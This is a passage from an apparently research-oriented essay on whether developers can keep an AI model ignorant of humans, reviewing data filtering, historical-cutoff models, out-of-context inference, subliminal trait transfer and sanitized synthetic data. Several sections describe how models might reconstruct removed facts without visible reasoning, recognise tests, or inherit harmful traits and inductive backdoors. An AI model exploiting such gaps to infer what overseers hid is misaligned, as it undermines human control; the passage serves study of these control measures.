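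Nobody has shown how to train a large language model with this kind of guarantee for facts about humans. Zhang and colleagues report that the general method can require an exponential number of comparisons between possible datasets. Their faster methods work for simple summaries, such as averages of data that follow a bell curve, or when the developer already knows how the attributes influence one another. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can calculate how each would change if a fact about humans, such as the room temperature they prefer, were different.

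Pufferfish privacy can also fail when a developer uses it more than once. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the method outputs the real dataset and a decoy, which is a random dataset from a world where the opposite secret is true. The dataset in which the secret is true always comes first, so a single output gives no clue about which one is real. If the developer runs the method again, the decoy will probably change but the real dataset will not, which exposes the real one completely.

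Bai and colleagues prove that a Pufferfish method can rule out such failures only if it also satisfies inequalities much like those of differential privacy. They also show how to convert existing private methods by rescaling epsilon according to how strongly records influence one another. The conversion can work well for data such as a person's movements, where each position depends mostly on the one before. It is less promising for the scrubbed corpus, where a fact about humans can influence every paper directly.

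### The choice of possible worlds

Each of these frameworks protects only the secrets on its list, so a developer who never thinks of room temperature as a clue won't protect it. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers has the same weakness. The guarantee also depends on the list of possible worlds. If the learner's expectations match none of them, the papers may shift its odds by more than the promised factor. Listing every conceivable world would avoid this, but by the "no free lunch" theorem the output would then be useless.

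Choosing the worlds is difficult but manageable for a hospital. Statisticians can compare many hospitals to estimate how diagnoses vary with age and sex, and Bai and colleagues study how to allow for moderate errors in such estimates. The developer of a scrubbed corpus would have to assign probabilities to the papers that beings with different bodies or habits would have written, but has only human papers to work from.

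## How ignorant are models trained on filtered text?

Even without a mathematical guarantee, a developer can remove documents or words on a subject before training, which is called data filtering, and then test what the model knows. Researchers have tried this with medicine, biology that could help someone make a weapon, and events after a chosen year.

### Removing medicine but keeping biology

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities. They wanted models that were as bad as possible at medicine but as good as possible at everything else, including biology, which overlaps with medicine. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

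Developers usually filter whole documents, dropping each page that a classifier labels as medical. But a page about farming may mention food poisoning once, so the developer has to either drop the whole page or keep the medical phrase. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a term from medicine or from computer security.

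To train this classifier, they needed text with a label on every token. They produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a single topic. They selected 600 components that respond to medicine. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these components responded strongly to it, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one component responded at all. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is clearly medical.

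The filter can then treat a medical token in two ways. Loss masking doesn't train the model to predict the token but leaves it in the text, where the model can still use it as context for later words. Removal masks the loss too, but also replaces the token with a fixed marker, which shows the model that something is missing but not which word it was.

The largest models trained on filtered text scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On commonly searched health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly, but scores on other sciences and non-science subjects did not noticeably change. Among models with 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently preserved more biology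 than document filtering for the same loss of medicine.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to hide a subject from a model. Biology bears on medicine in many ways, yet the models did not reconstruct medicine from it. However, they were small by current standards and had no chance to reason at length on the exams.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

A model that knows a little medicine and one that knows none can both score near chance on a hard exam, so Rathi and Radford also measured how well their filtered models predict medical text. They then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts it equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens removed, the estimate was less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it was about 1/30.

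The computing power needed for this kind of training rises with roughly the square of the number of parameters. The token-filtered model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with 330 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to smaller models.

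A filtered model can still have some medical knowledge despite the slowdown. An unfiltered model with 20 million parameters is very weak, but it has still learned something about which words go with "patient". If the slowdown stayed at 7,000, a developer could also offset it by training a larger model. By the same square rule, a filtered model with about 150 billion parameters would predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one with 1.8 billion.

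In the experiments, the slowdown grew with the size of the model. Larger filtered models still got better at medical text, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford think this trend could eventually reverse, making the curve "U-shaped", because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Christiano had a similar worry about hiding information from ever more capable models. The largest model in this study is far too small to settle the question.

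The filter worked even though its classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. But when the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. The classifier's own mistakes probably did less damage because many of them were on borderline words, whereas random flips also let through the most informative ones. We can therefore learn little from a scrubber's recall unless we know which mentions it misses.

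A developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by hiding everything that might be medical. In tests of this approach, larger models came closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine, because they could learn the other subjects from the remaining text. But models did worse at everything as the researchers filtered more.

Removing a subject also doesn't hide that something is missing. Rathi and Radford attached a simple classifier to each finished model's internal representations. It could tell medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The classifier had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had apparently learned to recognize which words were unfamiliar without learning what they meant.

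That can be useful to a developer. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. But a learner that can detect a gap in its training data has some evidence that somebody chose those data, which is a small step towards level 5. A marker wherever a paper had mentioned a person would be stronger evidence.

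### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, in *Deep Ignorance*. They targeted facts that are fairly harmless but tend to appear alongside the knowledge needed for biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a trained classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restored nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

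Ignorance is hard to measure with multiple-choice questions because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. On the standard test for this knowledge, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other language models could answer without seeing the question. In a second test, they hid the alternatives and measured the probability the model gave each answer. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the first test and no better than chance on the second.

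The researchers found no drop in performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. They also stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original hazard questions right, so the models were less capable than others of their size.

When trained further on text about the removed subject, the filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtered models have much less knowledge to recover, whereas earlier work suggested that safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge that is still there.

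The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who has the summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A different technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, made it harder for models to use the summary. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with a prompt containing the summary.

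The isolated learner could learn about humans from a prompt in the same way. The filtered models had an advantage, though, because they had learned ordinary biology and could fit the new facts into it. A learner that had never read about people would have less background for understanding a user's remark. But it would have learned English, so it could read an explanation.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the subject to the final phase of training. This did little to suppress the knowledge further, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the topic to improve their guesses on the tests. A scrubber that replaced facts about humans with invented ones might have the same problem, because even a false account of what people want shows that people exist and want things.

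### Models that should not know the future

Some researchers train language models only on old text to study how a model reasons about events it has never read about. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model, released in April 2026 and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Such models test filtering under favorable conditions, because it is much easier to decide whether a text dates from before 1931 than whether it reveals anything about people.

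The filter mostly worked. Levine and colleagues measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to talkie. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder to predict, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. But an earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, though it got several details wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This happened even though the researchers had filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for short sequences of words typical of later text.

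The leaked facts apparently did not form a coherent picture. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie called a second world war unlikely and described a 2026 in which steamships connect London and New York in ten days.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks more systematically. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025, describing each event in the question. A strict score required the correct year and at least one correct detail not in the question. A relaxed score required only the detail.

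| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before chat training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie after chat training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM before chat training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM after chat training (larger set) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

"Earlier" and "later" refer to each model's own cutoff year. Talkie's 0.9% corresponds to about nine of the 1,025 later events.

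These low percentages probably understate the leaks. Talkie's strict score on earlier events rose from 2.9% to 34.5% with chat training, most likely because it already had much of this knowledge and the training only taught it to answer questions. A test can miss leaked facts in the same way. Talkie also correctly dated the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme, to 1933 in an earlier run, but got no strict points for any later event in the final run. And a test of famous events can't detect subtler leaks, such as the social values of later decades, which Luo and colleagues consider difficult to find.

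### How the later text got in

Levine and colleagues mention misdated documents as one route for leaks, and Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own models to this problem. Library catalogues often list a journal under the year it began, so a filter based on those dates keeps every later volume. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably reached TypewriterLM through a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 likely reached an earlier version of the model through the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

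Old books can also contain later additions, such as a modern editor's introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' names and web addresses from their corpus for this reason. They report that another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is a trace of how people prepared the model's training data, which is the kind of information level 5 covers.

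Transcription is a third way for modern facts to leak in. All of talkie's text had to come from scans of printed pages. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems, which read scans more accurately than older software, sometimes insert modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many errors that a model learns only 30% as efficiently as it does from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises that figure to about 70%. The researchers are now building their own transcription system for old texts.

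The last route is the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also used one modern language model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version produced the numbered lists typical of web articles.

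Luo and colleagues tried to close this route. During chat training, they limited the model's answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They also built a new tokenizer from the old texts, which prevents the vocabulary leak described earlier. On most measures, the version with the larger training set followed instructions about as well as talkie did. But it still gave 1919 as the year the International Labour Organization began, and the researchers have not found the source of that information.

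Developers can't avoid these problems by telling a modern model to ignore what it knows. Such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on a question only indirectly (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Several groups have therefore trained historical models from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models based on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does the same for classical Chinese. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger successor to talkie in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie's 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest models of this kind.

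### What ignorance of the present costs

Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing power. On average, talkie did worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference, and the two models were similar at understanding language and working with numbers. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain talkie's lower scores on some tests. If they are right, talkie's ignorance of the later world did little harm by itself.

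The style of the questions also affects scores. Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A model trained on scrubbed papers could likewise do badly on ordinary tests because of their wording, even if it had learned the science.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples in a prompt. The models did far worse than ones trained on web text but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or small changes to an example. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A short prompt can therefore let a model use an idea that its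 training never covered, though so far only a little.

### Which of these subjects do humans resemble?

Medicine is fairly easy to remove because most of it occurs in text about medicine, but the French in GPT-2's training data was scattered through text about other things. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* listed rudimentary translation among the things GPT-2 could do without specific training. Rathi and Radford give an example of the text it learned from, in which a speaker says in English that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is not an imbecile. The English gives some clue to what the French means, so a model can learn something from even a short fragment. A filter that keeps English documents would keep this one. A token filter could remove the French, but only because French words are easy to recognize.

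In the historical models, by contrast, the leaks came from a small number of misdated or altered documents and from later training, since text from before 1931 shouldn't mention Roosevelt's presidency at all. The leaks that researchers noticed were mostly about major events. That may be partly because people ask about major events first, but such events also come up in many kinds of later writing, so a few stray documents are likely to mention them. The best-known facts about a subject are therefore probably the hardest to hide, and for humans these include the most basic ones, such as that people eat, sleep and talk to one another.

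Like medical text, the names of particular people and institutions can be separated from the rest of the training data. They are usually distinct words, most sentences in a scientific paper don't contain them, and a classifier can learn to find them. If a token filter hid nearly all of them, the model would probably be as ignorant of individual scientists as the filtered models were of the material on medical exams. It would probably lose little chemistry, since few results depend on who found them.

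How people think and act, which is level 4, shows in the order and emphasis of almost any argument, but unlike French, it has no recognizable words to filter. To remove it, a document filter would have to drop every paper in the scrubbed corpus, and a token filter would have to hide so many ordinary words that the model could become much worse at everything else.

O'Brien and colleagues wondered why filtering worked for hazardous biology when other teams had disappointing results with toxic language. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that require no precise knowledge. A surname or a laboratory's address is a precise fact, but the ability to predict people probably combines such facts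 with general patterns that run through most human writing, so filtering might remove only part of it.

None of these experiments tried to remove humans from the training data, so all of the models learned from text full of people. Talkie had never read about the world after 1930, but it had read millions of pages about ambition, jealousy and deceit. The experiments provide good evidence that a developer can hide a specialist subject, but very little evidence about whether a model can learn chemistry from human papers without learning how humans think. A token filter also can't hide what the selection of papers reveals, because that evidence isn't in any single word.

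## Can a model piece together what was removed?

Most of the leaks in the historical models came from later text that had slipped past the filter. But even if a filter misses nothing, a model could still learn a removed fact if enough of the remaining documents hint at it without any of them stating it. This is called out-of-context inference because the model absorbed the hints during training and does not see them in its context, the text it is given when answering a question.

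A model's inferences about removed information are hard to monitor. The model may write down its steps when it reasons about clues in a prompt, and developers can read them, but they can't see the steps if it combines the clues during training.

### The unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can piece together facts that their training data never states. Much like the developer of a scrubbed corpus, they worried that descriptions of ordinary laboratory procedures could still imply a dangerous fact after every statement of it had been removed.

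The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset that described five places by codes such as "City 50337". Each document gave the distance or compass direction between a coded place and a known city, such as that City 50337 is 11,800 km from Santiago. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't locate a place just from the nearest one. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded them to the nearest 100 km. With 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five wordings of each, there were 5,000 documents per place, plus 45 that compared the coded places with one another.

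No document identified City 50337 as Paris. When asked which cities the codes stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had learned to answer questions about a coded city. Given five dishes, four from nearby countries, it assigned a 57% probability to the one people eat there, compared with 20% for a random guess.

A model might answer "Paris" whatever the question because Paris is famous, so the researchers measured how often it gave the same answer when they asked about the other coded places. For multiple-choice questions, they compared it with GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did better than both baselines.

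The original GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had worked out the cities during training and wasn't just recalling a few documents when asked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model, which saw far fewer documents and was not allowed to reason in writing.

### Coins, functions and parities

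In one of the tasks that didn't depend on geography, each document reported a single flip of a named coin. Some models learned from a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others from one that landed heads 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

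All the models preferred 80% when asked to choose, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference was enough to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So the models had combined many weak hints, although GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably tell a biased coin from a fair one. Many facts about humans would leave similarly weak evidence in each paper in the scrubbed corpus.

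In the function task, the model saw examples such as f(19) = 6 and then had to write the rule, here dividing by 3 and rounding down. It succeeded with most of the simple functions, and even with x + 883 in a separate run. But it failed on x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3. In the parity task, several variables each had a secret value of 0 or 1, and the documents showed only whether the sum of a few of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%.

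The hardest task for the models was probably the one most like learning from the scrubbed corpus. Each document used one of the same two functions, chosen at random, without naming it or mentioning that there were two. GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than the baseline. Facts about humans in the scrubbed corpus would also lack labels. No paper would present its evidence as observations of "Species 50337", so a model would have to notice that there was something to explain.

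GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, though Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in more than size. They call the ability unreliable, and they thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex inferences. Far more capable models have appeared since, so their assessment may be out of date.

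### Inferring an identity

Later experiments tested whether models can infer who or what wrote a text. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

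GPT-4o could reliably identify only Pangolin, which answers in German. Seeing replies from Axolotl, which starts words with vowels, made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. This kind of inference matters for level 5, because a model that had read how companies test AI systems might recognize a test from its style. The weak results are somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o did identify Pangolin, whose German is a far more obvious clue than Axolotl's vowels.

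Models can also take on an identity that their training data only suggest. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports that the model then behaved as if it belonged to the 19th century in general. Betley and colleagues also found that training on details that were each harmless could lead a model to adopt a specific persona. A filter that checks documents one at a time would have no basis for removing any of those details.

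Such generalizations are hard to predict. Using about 100 examples for each, Terry trained one copy of a model to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their answers to political questions, but mostly in the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Perhaps the training had mainly taught them to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do.

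### Recognizing Paris or working it out

The main weakness of the city experiment as evidence about an isolated learner is that GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, which country it belongs to and what people eat there. The prompt also stated that each code stood for a real city, so the model only had to pick the right one from those it had learned about. Picking one of 5,000 large cities takes about 12 bits of information, while describing Paris to somebody who has never heard of cities would take far more.

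This earlier knowledge strongly affected the answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore chose five famous cities.

The model got Ankara wrong even though it had enough data to identify the city. The distances had random errors of up to 200 km, with a typical size of about 115 km, but a surveyor with 500 distances measured in all directions could average out most of the error and locate the city to within about 10 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Ankara from Istanbul, which is roughly 350 km away. The model's bias toward famous cities apparently outweighed this evidence.

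Experiments on the inner workings of models also suggest that they rely on existing concepts. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated several of the tasks with Google's Gemma 3 model. They found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in one direction. Adding such a vector directly, without changing the model's parameters, also worked. They suggest that the model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo, and that the vector pushes it towards that representation. A model trained on no text about people would have no such representation to be pushed towards.

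Associating a new fact with existing concepts can also produce false beliefs. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and found that this association leads to correct inferences when two concepts are causally related and to invented ones when they are not. An isolated learner that compared its makers with mice might therefore be roughly right about what they eat but badly mistaken about how they socialize.

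### What remains without prior knowledge

A model that had never read about cities could still work out a map from the distances alone. Enough distances between points on a globe fix their arrangement, except that the globe could be rotated or mirrored, and compass directions would settle which way is north. The model could then predict distances from City 50337 that weren't in its training data. But it couldn't work out that the city is called Paris or what people eat there, because the distances would be the same if the name and the food were different.

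Models trained from scratch can build such maps. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined a version of GPT-2 trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. For 99.6% of the intersections, a simple test of the model's internal activity could detect the intersection with at least 90% accuracy. The model also encoded which moves were possible from each intersection.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tests a case closer to the unnamed city. Its models solve geometry problems, such as finding a distance or deciding whether two lines cross, about 5,075 real cities that they know only as codes. Researchers can also add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and test whether further training fits them into the model's existing map. A related experiment, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026),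 also gives the model no coordinates, so it has to build its own map from relations between cities.

This approach avoids the problem of prior knowledge, but it makes the hidden structure unusually useful, because a map greatly helps a model trained to predict distances. A theory of who wrote the papers would help much less with predicting the text of the scrubbed corpus. The map experiments show that a model can discover structure nobody described to it, but they don't show that it would discover humans in a million papers about other subjects.

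An experiment on an invented planet could separate recognizing a known thing from working out an unknown one. A program would generate 1,000 cities with names, positions and foods. The foods would follow rules, for example that coastal cities eat fish and cold inland cities eat rye. Researchers would train three models of the same size from random parameters, with enough ordinary language to understand questions about the planet. All three would receive distances between every pair of cities, with codes in place of names for 50 of them. They would differ in what else they had read:

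- The first would read an encyclopedia of the whole planet, including entries on the 50 cities under their real names.
- The second would read the encyclopedia without those 50 entries.
- The third would read no encyclopedia.

The researchers would pair each model with an otherwise identical one that received shuffled distances, to measure how well guessing works. They would then ask the models for each coded city's name, position and food.

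All three models might learn the positions, but only the first could learn the names. The important test is whether the second could name the foods, because it would have to infer the rules from other cities and apply them to one it had never read about. An isolated learner would likewise have to apply what it knows about mice to its makers. If only the first model could name the foods, the result in *Connecting the Dots* would look like recognition. If the second could too, and improved with size, a developer would have much more reason to worry about level 3 facts. This would be weaker evidence about level 4, because human behaviour follows no rule as simple as eating fish on the coast.

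### How many steps a model can take

Inferring something about humans from physics or biology may take several steps. From a common room temperature, a learner might infer what temperature the makers find comfortable, then their body temperature, and then the kinds of protein that would work in their bodies. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much training a model needs to combine several facts without writing out the steps.

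Researchers trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 500 people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combined these facts, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. After training on about 20,000 questions, the models could answer nearly all new two-step questions. For three-step questions, they were only 2.5% accurate after 20,000 training questions and needed about 200,000 to reach 95%. For four-step questions, they needed two million, and were only 6% accurate with one million.

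The number of possible combinations seems to explain this growth. With 20 kinds of relation, there are 400 two-step combinations and 160,000 four-step ones. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. Teaching the easier questions first also greatly reduced the data needed, but the requirement still grew with the number of steps.

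Yao and colleagues gave their models questions with correct answers, an advantage the isolated learner would lack. The scrubbed corpus contains no worked examples of inferring facts about the people who wrote it, so a long chain of reasoning about humans is unlikely to form during training by itself. But this limit applies to reasoning that a model does in one pass, without writing out its steps. A system that can write out its thoughts could take the steps one at a time, if it had some reason to start.

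### When a model rewrites the data

A developer might try to break up the hints by having a language model rewrite every paper. This can remove clues that a word list would miss, but the rewriter may add clues of its own. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Researchers told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

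When the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, a short calculation explains why this can happen. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. For any given input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

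Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer, even if the input is only a list of numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting parameters, because that student's outputs depend on its parameters in a different way.

Gisler and colleagues tested a case much closer to scrubbing. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Training on 10,000 of these paraphrases raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with training on paraphrases by a neutral teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3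 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance.

The preference for dolphins transferred almost as strongly when the sentences criticized dolphins. A developer can't rule out such effects by reading the rewritten text, since each sentence may have exactly the intended meaning. The researchers read some of the paraphrases, mainly ones that a second checking model had flagged, but people didn't systematically check the meaning, so subtle differences may have remained. The teacher and student were also copies of the same model.

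### When traits pass between models

Subliminal learning is usually much weaker between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that favoured cats wrote a million number sequences. Another copy of Qwen trained on these sequences named cats as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama model trained on them did so in only a few percent.

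The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's parameters instead of just a small set of added ones. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those in training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a trait to transfer while adjusting all the parameters of a small model.

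Tang and colleagues also showed that the effect doesn't require the teacher and student to have the same starting parameters, training data or design, but its size depended heavily on what they shared. When both came from the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and their typical increase was 35 points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, and their typical increase was 0.8 points.

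A newly created learner would probably pick up little of this kind from a rewriter. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, students taken from the first 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference from teachers that had a strong one. The learner would pass that stage while reading the rewritten papers, but it would still lack the relevant concepts. Without a concept of a dolphin, for example, it couldn't start to prefer dolphins. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that students mainly learn a steering vector, and that a preference doesn't pass on if the model represents it too weakly for steering to work.

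Whether a student can learn something entirely new in this way depends on what it sees besides the teacher's text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have picked up from existing text. They then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the teacher's unrelated writing. When the student also saw the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next words, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student saw only the text, its predictions explained none of the variation, though it did learn to answer in the right format. Text alone did improve a skill the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%.

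A developer who used a rewriter would give the learner only text, and could easily choose a design and starting parameters different from the rewriter's. Detailed knowledge of people would therefore be unlikely to pass through hidden signals alone. The risk would be much greater if the developer saved money by starting the learner from a copy of the rewriter, but that copy would already contain knowledge about humans.

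Ordinary traces of the rewriter are a bigger problem. It learned from human writing what to explain, what to leave out and what counts as surprising, and it would apply those judgments to a million papers. Rewriting could hide the habits of individual laboratories behind one uniform style, but that style would itself be evidence of how people think, at level 4. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generates the data for unwanted traits, since inspecting the data isn't enough. Here the unwanted trait is knowledge of humans, which the rewriter needs in order to recognize what to remove.

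## Can training data be shown to carry no information about humans?

Filtering and rewriting both start from papers that people wrote, so a developer can never be sure that they have found every clue about humans. The alternative is to generate the training data with a program that people influence as little as possible. A developer can then prove an upper limit on how much information about humans the data contain. But such data also contain much less information about the rest of the world.

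### Data that other beings could have produced

In *Side-channels*, the AI safety researcher davidad proposed a strict standard for sanitized training data. The training inputs should be just as likely in an alternate universe where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI, and where atoms obey the Bohr model, an outdated theory in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. By Bayes' rule, if the data are equally probable in two worlds, they can't help even a perfect reasoner tell which one it is in. To hide humans completely, the data must be equally probable in every world the learner might consider. The condition then amounts to Pufferfish privacy with an epsilon of 0 for every secret about the makers, except that the developer meets it by choosing the data instead of adding noise.

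Davidad's main example is the board game Go. A program that learns by playing against itself starts with random moves and uses no human games. He thinks this may be why people tend to feel that even an arbitrarily strong Go program wouldn't kill them. His other example is a simulator in which semi-rigid objects with random shapes move according to Newton's laws. He expects the simulator to be more useful for engineering than Go, but potentially riskier.

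davidad argues that a mathematical function has the same result on any computer in any universe, so a program that only computes such a function can learn about its surroundings only from its inputs. It might also infer that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, though he isn't sure of even that. Some commenters doubt that real hardware can isolate a program so well. He replies that without clocks, networks or other unpredictable inputs, only rare and random errors would get in.

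### An upper limit on what the data reveal

Go probably doesn't meet the condition exactly, because silicon octopuses might never invent it. Suppose the chance of choosing Go as training data was 1 in 100 for humans and 1 in 100,000 for the octopuses. Seeing Go would then multiply a learner's odds in favour of humans by 1,000, which is about 10 bits of evidence. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but we can still limit the total.

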